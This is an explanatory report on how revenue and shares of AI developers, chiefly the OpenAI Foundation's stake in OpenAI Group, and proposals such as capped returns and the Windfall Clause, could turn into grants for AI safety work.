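# Foundation-held profits from AI developers and the funding of safety work

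## How AI revenue can become money for safety work

Some companies that develop advanced AI have legal structures meant to direct part of their wealth, or part of the power over their decisions, to a public purpose. That wealth could fund AI safety work, which includes research, testing and policy work that aims to keep AI systems under human control and to limit the harm people can do with them. The largest case is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of OpenAI's operating business, OpenAI Group, and holds a large block of its shares.

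On paper, the OpenAI Foundation is one of the richest charities in the world. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity* (2026) that its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year, or about 0.025% of that value. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the foundation received its present shares only in late October 2025, and its giving has grown since. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Still, $1 billion is about 0.6% of $167 billion, and only part of the grant money is for AI safety.

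The main comparison is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It has no parent charity, but an outside trust elects four of its seven directors.

This account of the OpenAI case covers five dates. The history up to the recapitalization comes from Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a legal study of both companies.

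- December 2015: OpenAI starts as a nonprofit research laboratory.
- March 2019: OpenAI announces a "capped-profit" subsidiary, in which investors' returns stop at a fixed multiple of what they put in.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes its recapitalization, a rearrangement of who owns what, and the nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation.
- 24 March 2026: the foundation announces its first billion-dollar grant plan, as Observer reported in *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).
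- 4 December 2026: news outlets report the foundation's new tax filing, which The New York Times had obtained.

### Five steps from a payment to a grant

Between a customer's payment and a safety grant the money has to pass through five steps.

1. Revenue. Customers pay for subscriptions or for access to a model. This step fails if they leave, or if a rival forces prices down.
2. Profit or share value. The company earns more than it spends, or investors come to believe that one day it will, and its shares gain value. This step fails if costs outrun revenue and investors stop believing.
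3. A legal claim. A charity holds a right to part of the profit or of the share value. This step fails if other people have to be paid first, or if the company and its investors manage to renegotiate the terms.
4. Conversion into cash. The charity collects a dividend or sells some of its shares. This step fails if there are no buyers, if a contract forbids the sale, or if the charity would rather wait for a higher price.
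5. Allocation. Somebody decides what the cash is for. This step fails, from the standpoint of safety, if all of it goes to other good causes.

The steps multiply. For a charity that holds shares, and in a given year:

safety grants = company value × charity's share of it × fraction turned into cash × fraction given to safety

At the recapitalization, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. That implies the company was worth about $500 billion. As a made-up example, if the foundation sold 1% of its stake in a year and gave a tenth of the proceeds to safety, safety work would receive $130 million. That sum would double if the company's value doubled, or if the foundation decided to give a fifth of the proceeds instead of a tenth. It would be zero if the stake were worthless, if the foundation sold none of it, or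 if none of the proceeds went to safety.

OpenAI shows how differently the steps can behave within one company. Its revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, which describes financial documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. By the end of November 2026, annualized revenue was about $50 billion, though EconoTimes reported that this was no higher than two months earlier and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections.

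OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the company was on track to burn through $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. A charity with a claim only on OpenAI's yearly profits would have received nothing for 2025. Yet in March 2026 investors put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion because they expected profits later. A claim on shares can therefore be very valuable in a year when a claim on profits is worth nothing. It can also lose value if investors lower their expectations, even when revenue hasn't changed.

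Wealth held in shares is hard to spend. Inside Philanthropy (2026) describes the foundation as rich "on paper", and notes that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public but had not decided when. A stock market listing gives a shareholder many more possible buyers, but not necessarily immediate cash. When Anthropic listed, most existing holders had to accept limits on selling for up to 180 days, and its co-founders for up to 365, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The price can change in the meantime. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to around $99 later the same day.

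Even when every earlier step has worked, a foundation's money may not reach safety work if the foundation allocates it to other causes. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) that nearly all of the money the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025 went to 208 community organisations, for work such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy. These may be good grants, but they are not AI safety work in the sense used here.

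### Charities, public benefit corporations and shares

A charity is an organisation with a public purpose and no owners. It can earn money, employ people and hold shares in a business, but it cannot pay out its surplus as profit to the people who run it. US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations, with stricter rules for private foundations. The OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

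A charity's stated purpose limits what it may spend money on. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people across a wide variety of tasks, "benefits all of humanity". That wording covers safety research, but it covers medical research and job training about as well, so it doesn't by itself reserve any money for safety. When the recapitalization closed, Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* an initial $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience". The foundation uses the second term for work that includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models. Taylor didn't say how the money would be divided between the two areas or set a deadline.

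A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. It can pay dividends to shareholders like any other company, but Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations.

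The duty to balance does not require directors to spend money on safety. Directors who weigh safety and then decide to put the money into a new data centre may well have met their legal duty. Weiss also doubts that the form gives directors much more freedom to put safety first. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already do so if they can plausibly present it as good for shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions. If he is right, knowing that a company is a public benefit corporation is little help in predicting how much money will reach safety work, and one has to look at who chooses the directors and who holds the shares.

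A share is a unit of ownership in a company. In the simplest case, someone with a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the votes and gets a tenth of any dividend, but start-ups rarely work this way. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital investors usually ask for board seats and for preferred shares, which put their holders ahead of others when the company pays out. Suppose investors put $200 million into a start-up in return for preferred shares that entitle them to get their money back first, and the company later sells for $150 million. The investors take all $150 million. The founders and staff, who hold ordinary shares, get nothing because they have the residual claim, which is the right to whatever is left after everyone with a prior claim has been paid.

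What a charity receives therefore depends on its place in the order of payment as well as the size of its stake. OpenAI Group no longer has such an order among its shareholders. OpenAI states that they all now own the same type of stock and gain in proportion as its value rises.

### Control rights and cash-flow rights

Control rights are powers over a company's decisions, such as appointing directors or approving or blocking a sale. Cash-flow rights are claims on a company's profits or on the value of its shares. A foundation can have either without the other.

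Suppose a hypothetical company, Alder, has five directors and 1,000 ordinary shares worth $1 million each. In one version, a foundation owns a single special share that elects three of the directors and pays nothing. Alder's value then rises from $1 billion to $10 billion. The directors it elected can keep a large safety team on the payroll and hold back a product that needs more testing. But the foundation has no more money than before, and it has to refuse if a university asks for a research grant.

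In another version, the foundation has no special share but owns 260 of the ordinary shares, without voting rights. The rise in value turns its $260 million into $2.6 billion, enough to fund outside laboratories for decades. However, if Alder's directors decide to disband the safety team, the foundation can object but cannot stop them.

Giving the foundation both kinds of right solves these two problems but creates a third. Suppose its directors want to delay a product for safety reasons, and the delay would reduce Alder's value by $100 million. With 26% of the shares, the foundation would lose $26 million that it could have given away, so it has a financial reason to allow the release. But a serious accident might reduce the value of the shares far more than a delay would, and a long-term owner has reason to care about that. Which reason is stronger probably depends on how likely and how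 visible the accident is. Taylor presents the link between the company's success and the charity's resources as an advantage, and it plainly is one for the size of the grants.

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group and owns 26% of its shares. It appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time, through special rights that no other shareholder has. Its shares alone would not give it that power. When the recapitalization closed, Microsoft held slightly more, roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

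At Anthropic, voting rights are not proportional to financial rights. The seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), but have 50.1% of the vote through one special share. The trust's position is more like the first version of Alder. Its single share elects a majority of the board, but Weiss reports that the financial claim attached to the trust's stock is "very small". The trust therefore cannot influence safety by making large grants.

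A board can also have less power than its formal control suggests. Investors, suppliers of computing power and key staff all have something the company needs, and Weiss argues that even directors who care only about the public interest may give way if the company would otherwise fail. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

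### Safety spending inside and outside the company

Internal safety spending is the staff, computing power and time that a developer devotes to its own safety work. External safety grants fund outside organisations that do research, testing or policy work on AI safety. For example, according to Observer, the OpenAI nonprofit's grants in 2024 included $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

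A company pays its own safety team out of revenue or investors' money, before there is any profit, so internal safety spending doesn't require a charity, shares or a sale. It depends on whether directors and managers want it, and therefore on who holds control rights. External grants from a foundation require a cash-flow right, a way to turn that right into cash, and a decision to spend the cash on safety.

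The company's budget is also far larger than the foundation's grants. According to Jacobs, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. One percent of that is about $192 million, more than four times everything the foundation gave away that year. A small shift in the company's budget could therefore outweigh a large change in the foundation's grants, in either direction. If the foundation added $100 million in safety grants while the company cut $200 million from its safety teams, total safety spending would fall by $100 million even though the published grant total rose.

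Money is an imperfect measure for comparing safety work inside and outside AI developers, since the two do different things. Staff at a developer can study a model long before its release, using the company's computers. Outside researchers often lack that access, but they can publish results the developer dislikes without risking their jobs.

Internal spending is also harder for the public to check. A US charity lists its grants in its tax return, and OpenAI's return for 2024 shows $7.6 million in grants. A company can include its safety budget in a much larger research figure without listing it separately. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News for *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that people look mostly at the nonprofit's finances, but that it is equally important whether the product serves humanity as its makers intended. He cautioned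 that tax forms are poorly suited to showing this.

The public often has only companies' promises about their internal spending on safety. On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a message that the company's talent would have to be directed towards checking that its systems are safe, "even more so than it has already" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He named no sum or share of the budget.

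Some early evidence suggests that OpenAI's structure is working better for grantmaking than for oversight of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, concluded in September 2026 that the nonprofit had made progress, "if perhaps slowly", towards its philanthropic goals. The group also warned that the nonprofit did not seem to be supervising OpenAI Group as closely as the restructuring agreements intended, and that it might lack the staff and access to do so. This is a critic's judgment, and the group concedes that much of the relevant information is not public.

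## Capped returns and promises to share extreme profits

Until October 2025, the OpenAI nonprofit was entitled to whatever profits remained after investors and employees had received their capped returns. The foundation's current shareholding replaced that claim. People still disagree about whether the exchange was a good one, which depends mainly on how large OpenAI's profits turn out to be and when they arrive.

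### OpenAI's terms of 2019

By 2019 OpenAI had raised about $130 million of its initial $1 billion goal, as Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert at UCLA, recounts in the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. Its leaders expected to need billions for computing power and staff. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a new partnership that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge.

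OpenAI's first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, for which the cap would apply only after it had returned $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, as the company made progress and the risk fell. Employees' returns were also capped, and anything beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI forecast that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff, which would leave most of the money to the nonprofit.

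Returns above a hundredfold are very rare, though not unheard of. Peter Thiel turned $500,000 in Facebook into more than $1 billion, over 2,000 times his money, according to Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*. But investors in nearly all start-ups would never reach a hundredfold cap, so the nonprofit's claim was in effect a bet that OpenAI would become one of the most profitable companies in history.

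A company can keep reinvesting its profits, so someone also has to decide when to pay them out. OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's board to hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only members without a stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees. Investors had little ground for complaint if the payouts never came, because OpenAI had warned them in the operating agreement that the company might never make a profit and advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

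The cap was also supposed to make owners less inclined to put profit ahead of the public interest, but Weiss doubts that it could. Large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups to get early access to the technology or to win customers for their own products, and a cap on financial returns doesn't weaken either motive. An investor can also earn money by selling to the start-up. For example, OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud computing, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. These payments are a cost to OpenAI rather than a return on Microsoft's investment.

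Weiss adds that a cap can hurt safety by making owners more cautious about money. An investor whose gains stop at a fixed point has less reason to give up profit today for a more valuable company later, and stricter safety standards often involve that trade.

### Microsoft's share and the later caps

OpenAI never published a full list of its caps, so most of what outsiders know about the later ones comes from press reports and executives' remarks.

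*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025), citing news coverage, reports that as of March 2024 Microsoft had a 49% stake in OpenAI and a right to up to 75% of its profits until it had recovered its investment. "Stake" may not mean ownership here. According to Chan Loui, OpenAI's website called Microsoft a "minority owner" until December 2023, when it was changed to say that Microsoft held only an interest in the profits. She suspects that questions from antitrust authorities prompted the change.

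She also puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its investment. That seems inconsistent with Sam Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was "single digits now", recorded in the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Perhaps the higher multiple applied only to Microsoft's early investment. The difference matters because a hundredfold cap on a $10 billion investment would let an investor take $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything.

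The same post cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the post appeared. If the reports are right and the increase compounds, a 10x cap would become about 25x after five years and about 62x after ten, and returns may never reach a cap that rises this fast.

Microsoft reportedly had a separate claim on OpenAI's revenue, which Transformer puts at roughly 20%. For 2025 that would come to about $2.6 billion, even though OpenAI made a loss that year. Payments from revenue are taken out before profits are divided, so they reduce what is left for every owner, whether or not their claim is capped.

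### When a residual claim pays more than a share

A simplified formula shows what the nonprofit stood to receive. Let D be all the profit that OpenAI ever distributes to its owners. Let K be the sum of each investment multiplied by its cap, which is the most that the capped holders can take between them. Then:

nonprofit's receipts = max(0, D − K)

The nonprofit receives nothing until D exceeds K, then receives every further dollar. Suppose, with invented figures, that early investors put in $100 million with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and later groups put in $10 billion with a cap of 10 times and $15 billion with a cap of 6 times. The three groups can receive at most $10 billion, $100 billion and $90 billion, so K is $200 billion. The hundredfold cap accounts for only a twentieth of K because the early investors put in so little.

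The formula assumes that the nonprofit is paid strictly last, treats employees as another group of capped holders, and ignores the time value of money. Microsoft's reported right to 75% of early profits doesn't change the result, since it affects only how quickly Microsoft is paid relative to the other investors.

A plain 26% share, the size of the stake the foundation received in 2025, pays 0.26 × D from the first dollar. The two claims pay the same amount, about $70 billion each, when D − 200 = 0.26 × D, which gives D = 200/0.74, or about $270 billion.

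| Total profit distributed (D) | Residual claim, K = $200 billion | 26% share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $500 billion | $300 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Nobody knows D in advance, so the comparison also depends on probabilities. Suppose OpenAI will distribute either $150 billion or $2 trillion, with a one-in-five chance of the larger amount. The residual claim has a four-in-five chance of paying nothing, but it is worth $360 billion on average, against about $135 billion for the share. The two would be worth the same on average if the chance of the larger amount fell to about 3%. A residual claim suits an owner who believes in extreme outcomes and doesn't need the money soon.

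### What the nonprofit gave up in 2025

Critics of the recapitalization take extreme outcomes seriously, or at least think that OpenAI's own statements commit it to doing so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that most of OpenAI's expected profit comes from the portion above $1 trillion. The nonprofit would have received nearly all of that portion under the old terms and receives about a quarter under the new ones. He puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thinks one can make a plausible case for over $500 billion. The Midas Project, a watchdog group he quotes, says the nonprofit gave up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" it was already entitled to.

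The formula provides a rough check on these figures. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by Matt Levine, a financial columnist, that the old caps added up to about $272 billion. With K at $272 billion, the nonprofit loses $250 billion if OpenAI distributes about $705 billion in total, and $500 billion if it distributes about $1.04 trillion. Neither total looks absurd for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. The Midas Project's claim that the nonprofit was entitled to the "vast majority" of the company's cash flows requires a larger D, since the nonprofit's share would reach 80% only once total distributions passed about $1.4 trillion.

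The critics' case is weakest in its estimate of K. Mowshowitz himself thinks Levine's figure was too low when Levine made it, and money raised since then would have added to it. The reported 20% annual increase in the caps matters even more. If $272 billion grew at that rate for ten years, K would be about $1.7 trillion and the break-even point about $2.3 trillion. Below that point, the nonprofit would have received less under the old caps than from a 26% share, even if OpenAI had been enormously successful. Valuing the old claim as if the caps were fixed may therefore overstate the loss by a lot.

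Mowshowitz also corrected his first version, in which he assumed that OpenAI's $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's interest. The valuation already included that interest, so there was no further value to add.

In late 2024, OpenAI argued that it "must" restructure, and that a successful business would leave the nonprofit "well funded, better sustained" and better placed to pursue its mission, as Transformer reports. Altman later gave a different reason, writing in a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did.

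If Altman is right about competition, extreme profits are less likely and the residual claim was worth less than the critics think. But in that case the cap would probably never have limited investors' returns, so they should not have cared much about removing it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui, took investors' eagerness to remove the cap as a sign that the business might be worth far more than the sums under discussion. This evidence is suggestive at best, because investors also wanted ordinary shares they could sell in a public offering.

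A better argument for OpenAI is that the caps themselves reduced D. If new investors refuse capped terms, the company raises less and earns less, and the nonprofit may receive less from a large share of a small total than from about a quarter of a larger one. With K at $200 billion, suppose the capped company would have distributed $300 billion, leaving $100 billion for the nonprofit. A 26% share matches that if the uncapped company distributes about $385 billion, which is 28% more. But if the capped company would have distributed $500 billion, the uncapped one must distribute about $1.15 trillion, more than twice as much. The argument is therefore strongest if OpenAI is moderately successful and weakest if it is very successful, as its leaders predict.

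Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI could have offered uncapped terms to new investors and kept the caps on money it had already received. Even if future fundraising required uncapped shares, he says, that was no reason to give existing investors a gain for which they paid nothing. Some of those investors reportedly had a right to demand their money back if OpenAI did not restructure, but he finds it implausible that people who had bought in at a valuation under $200 billion would want a refund when the company was worth $500 billion.

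For safety work, the most important question may be when the money arrives. Wiblin argued before the deal that the critical period for funding safety research and AI governance is before AGI arrives. He expected that by the time OpenAI is a mature business with large profits to distribute, the technology will have taken shape and a foundation's grants will be "a drop in the bucket". A claim that pays only after K has been met is almost bound to pay too late by this standard. In 2022 the nonprofit had about $19 million in assets, far too little to finance the grants that the foundation has approved since.

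*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Levine jokingly imagines the extreme case. OpenAI builds a benevolent superintelligence, writes its investors a cheque for their capped return and says goodbye, and capitalism ends. The joke illustrates a real problem with the residual claim, which pays the most in outcomes where the least safety work remains for grants to fund.

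Wiblin observes that foundations working on AI safety find it hard to give away more than a few billion dollars, and that the field can grow only so fast. If so, the difference between $1.3 trillion and $4.8 trillion hardly matters for safety research, though it matters a great deal for other public purposes, such as supporting people who lose their jobs. The critics are probably right that the nonprofit gave up a claim with a higher expected value, unless the caps were rising by 20% a year. For safety grants, however, several billion dollars this decade is probably worth more than trillions afterwards.

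Shares don't guarantee early money either, and Wiblin thought it would be inconsistent with the nonprofit's mission to take only equity that it could not sell for decades. Chan Loui suggested a mixture of cash and shares, perhaps with a compulsory cash payment each year. Such a payment could also have been added to the old residual claim, so the nonprofit did not strictly have to choose between early money and a claim on extreme profits. The deal gave the nonprofit a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which restores some of the upside, though OpenAI did not say how much.

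### The Windfall Clause

OpenAI's caps applied to one company, which could renegotiate them with its investors. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a more general version. Any AI developer could sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they ever reach an unprecedented level. OpenAI helped fund the work.

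The promise depends on profits as a fraction of gross world product, the combined output of every country in a year. The group gave an illustrative schedule, which works like income tax brackets:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Portion of profit in this bracket to donate |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

Setting the thresholds as fractions of world output keeps them meaningful if AI makes the whole economy grow. The small payments in the second bracket are meant to make it harder for a company to claim later that it never intended to be bound by the contract, since it will already have been paying under it.

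The worked example is set in 2060 and assumes world output of $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. A company with $5 trillion in profit owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

The proposed donation is a much smaller claim on profits than either of OpenAI's arrangements. If the company paid out the $5 trillion, a 26% shareholder would receive $1.3 trillion, and a residual claimant would receive all of it once the caps were met. On this schedule, the donation exceeds 26% of profits only when profits pass about 13% of world output. The thresholds are also very high. When the proposal appeared, the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits reached the second bracket. Apple's 2018 profits were about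 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

The group kept the burden light so that companies could agree to the promise. Directors have to justify a donation as being in the company's interest, and courts judge such decisions by what the directors could expect at the time. If a company has a 1% chance of reaching the 2060 outcome, and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever, the promise costs about $649 million today, discounted at 10% a year. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year. In return, the company might hope for goodwill from customers, easier recruitment, and less risk that governments will tax or seize its profits.

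The promise gets harder to make as the technology advances. If the same calculation keeps the annual payment and discount rate but puts the windfall ten years away instead of 41, with a probability of 10%, the expected cost rises from $649 million to roughly $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, since a company with a clear prospect of a windfall has more to lose by signing. The legal argument also weakens, because it relies on the expected cost being low.

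### Evasion and enforcement

A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong incentive to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways it might try. To stop it from booking profits in a subsidiary or parent company that never signed, they would bind the parent and count the whole group's profits together. The company might also sell its AI systems to a competitor that isn't bound, but the proceeds would count as profit, so its shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid.

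A more serious risk is that the company pays the money out as dividends before the donation falls due. The group answers that US companies may pay dividends only out of their surplus, after allowing for what they owe, and that a binding promise is a debt. This argument fails if the promise is not binding. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a study of how to draft the clause under English law, treats dividends as a real danger and recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the start, adding duties of good faith, and expressly forbidding the evasive conduct.

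The simplest way for a developer to avoid sharing profits may be to put all its revenue into data centres, so that it reports little profit and owes little. The payment schedule rises gradually partly to weaken this temptation, since a signatory always keeps at least half of each extra dollar of profit. The group also considers basing payments on the company's market value, which managers can't push down without upsetting shareholders, but then a company might owe money in a year without profits.

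Enforcement is harder still. Any company that owed large sums under the clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and could outspend its opponents in court or bribe and threaten the people who make and apply the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcement, making the company pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the recipients a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. They don't claim that these measures would be enough. In a shorter conference paper, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede that the clause probably cannot by itself deal with a company that deliberately ignores its legal commitments.

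Investors may avoid a company that has pledged part of its future profits. One proposed remedy is for signatories to donate shares instead of cash and sell new investors preferred shares that rank ahead of the charity's. This would help the company raise money, but it would weaken the promise, because the charity would again be among the last to be paid.

The Windfall Clause would not reserve money for AI safety. It is aimed mainly at unemployment and inequality, and it leaves the choice of causes to a body that nobody has yet designed. Large payments would begin only after a company had earned a windfall, too late for research meant to make that company's AI safe in the first place.

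The clause might improve safety even before any company pays out under it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a mathematical model of companies racing to build transformative AI, where each can trade safety for a better chance of winning. When no company has a clear lead in the model, some version of the clause often removes the conflict between safety and profit, and in theory it can guarantee full safety while leaving every company better off. The intuition is that a company gains less by cutting corners if it must share the prize. The result holds within the model and for early agreements, and it presumably also requires companies to believe that the others will pay.

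### Whether any developer has signed

There is no public record of an AI developer signing a Windfall Clause. Developers' ignorance of the clause is unlikely to explain this, since by 2023 two of the proposal's six authors, Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI, and a third, Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind, according to Vox. Signatories may also find it harder to earn the hoped-for goodwill, because the English study advises them not to promote the clause loudly or urge competitors to join, in case doing so breaks competition law.

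Among large developers, OpenAI came closest to a promise to share extreme profits when it capped investors' returns, which O'Keefe and colleagues list as a variant of their idea. Since OpenAI dropped the caps, developers have moved towards pledging shares. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company, subject to stockholders' approval, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. Pledged shares have value even without record profits, but the fraction pledged does not rise if profits become extreme. Anthropic gave the effects of AI on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, but had not yet explained who would decide how to use it.

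## The OpenAI Foundation's shares and how they become cash

In October 2025 the OpenAI nonprofit exchanged its claim on extreme profits for 26% of OpenAI Group's shares and a warrant, a right to receive or buy more shares if a stated condition is met. Neither Taylor's announcement nor OpenAI's description of the new structure includes a cash payment to the foundation, although Chan Loui had suggested one. The foundation therefore had great wealth in shares but little cash to spend.

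OpenAI states that the foundation's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. The California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities with assets in the state, agreed in a memorandum of understanding not to object. He relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit, so his agreement is not an independent estimate of what the nonprofit gave up.

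### From $14 million to $167 billion

The nonprofit had one employee and received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. It began 2025 with net assets of about $14 million. EconoTimes reports that by the end of 2025 it had about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares.

Most of the increase reflects a change in the kind of claim the nonprofit held. At the end of 2024, it already had a claim on OpenAI's future profits, but it reported total assets of only $14.7 million, so it can't have recorded that claim at anything near market value.

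If 26% of OpenAI Group was worth $140.2 billion, the whole company was worth $140.2 billion / 0.26, or about $539 billion, 8% more than the $500 billion implied at the recapitalization two months earlier. In March 2026, investors valued the company at $730 billion before adding $122 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (2026). At that price, a 26% stake would be worth about $190 billion. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, even after the company had lowered its target, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

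OpenAI Group has no stock market price, so these valuations depend on what a limited number of investors agreed to pay for a small part of the company. The foundation could not expect to sell its whole stake at the same price.

### The warrant

The $26.8 billion in rights to shares is almost certainly the warrant. 凤凰网 describes the assets in the tax filing as shares and warrants, and OpenAI's account of the structure includes no other right for the foundation to receive shares.

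The warrant expires after 15 years, in 2040, and gives the foundation more shares only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold by then. OpenAI also calls this a "valuation milestone", but a company's valuation can rise tenfold without its share price doing so, because issuing new shares can add to the valuation. If OpenAI measures the rise from the share price at the recapitalization, a tenfold increase would make the company worth $5 trillion if it had issued no new shares since. The shares it sold in March 2026 alone raise that to about $5.8 trillion.

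A tenfold rise in 15 years requires average growth of about 17% a year. Going by the latest valuation, the share price may already have doubled. If it has, growth of about 12% a year from here would be enough.

OpenAI adds that the foundation will receive more shares the further the price exceeds the threshold. That fits a common arrangement in which the holder of a warrant pays for its new shares by giving some of them up. Suppose the share price starts at $1 and the warrant covers 100 shares at $10 each. If the price ends at $20, the right to buy is worth 100 × ($20 − $10) = $1,000, and the foundation receives that value in shares at $20 each, which is 50 shares. If the price ends at $40, it receives 75 shares, and if the price ends at $10 or less, it receives none.

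As Transformer pointed out, OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, but a rough minimum can be inferred from the filing. A right to buy a share cannot be worth more than the share itself, so rights worth $26.8 billion should cover shares that were worth at least that much, or about 5% of the company.

The true number is probably much higher, since the warrant pays only after a tenfold rise. Assuming 4% interest, the Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price such rights, gives about 10% of the company if the share price is very volatile (60% a year) and about 23% if it is less volatile (40% a year). These inputs are guesses, and whoever valued the warrant for the filing may have used another method.

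The warrant could make the foundation much richer in the 2040s, but it will hardly help pay for safety work before then. For that purpose, the foundation's wealth at the end of 2025 was closer to $140 billion than to $167 billion.

### Why the shares pay no dividend

Shareholders usually get cash through dividends, but OpenAI Group cannot afford to pay them. It had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. Asianet Newsable, citing the Financial Times, gives a net loss of about $39 billion, of which about $30 billion was an accounting charge. The charge arose because OpenAI's investors used to hold convertible rights, which accounting rules treated as debts of the company, and these debts grew on paper whenever OpenAI became more valuable. Without this charge and other non-cash costs, the loss was $8 billion.

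The figures come from leaked accounts, and Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, found them hard to interpret. But none of them shows a profit to distribute.

A company can legally pay a dividend while making a loss if it has the surplus that the law requires, and OpenAI has raised so much money that it may have one. It ended September 2026 with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Hindustan Times. But it has also committed to around $750 billion in computing by the end of the decade, about 15 times its annualized revenue. Investors who have just put in money to pay for data centres are unlikely to want the company to return it as dividends.

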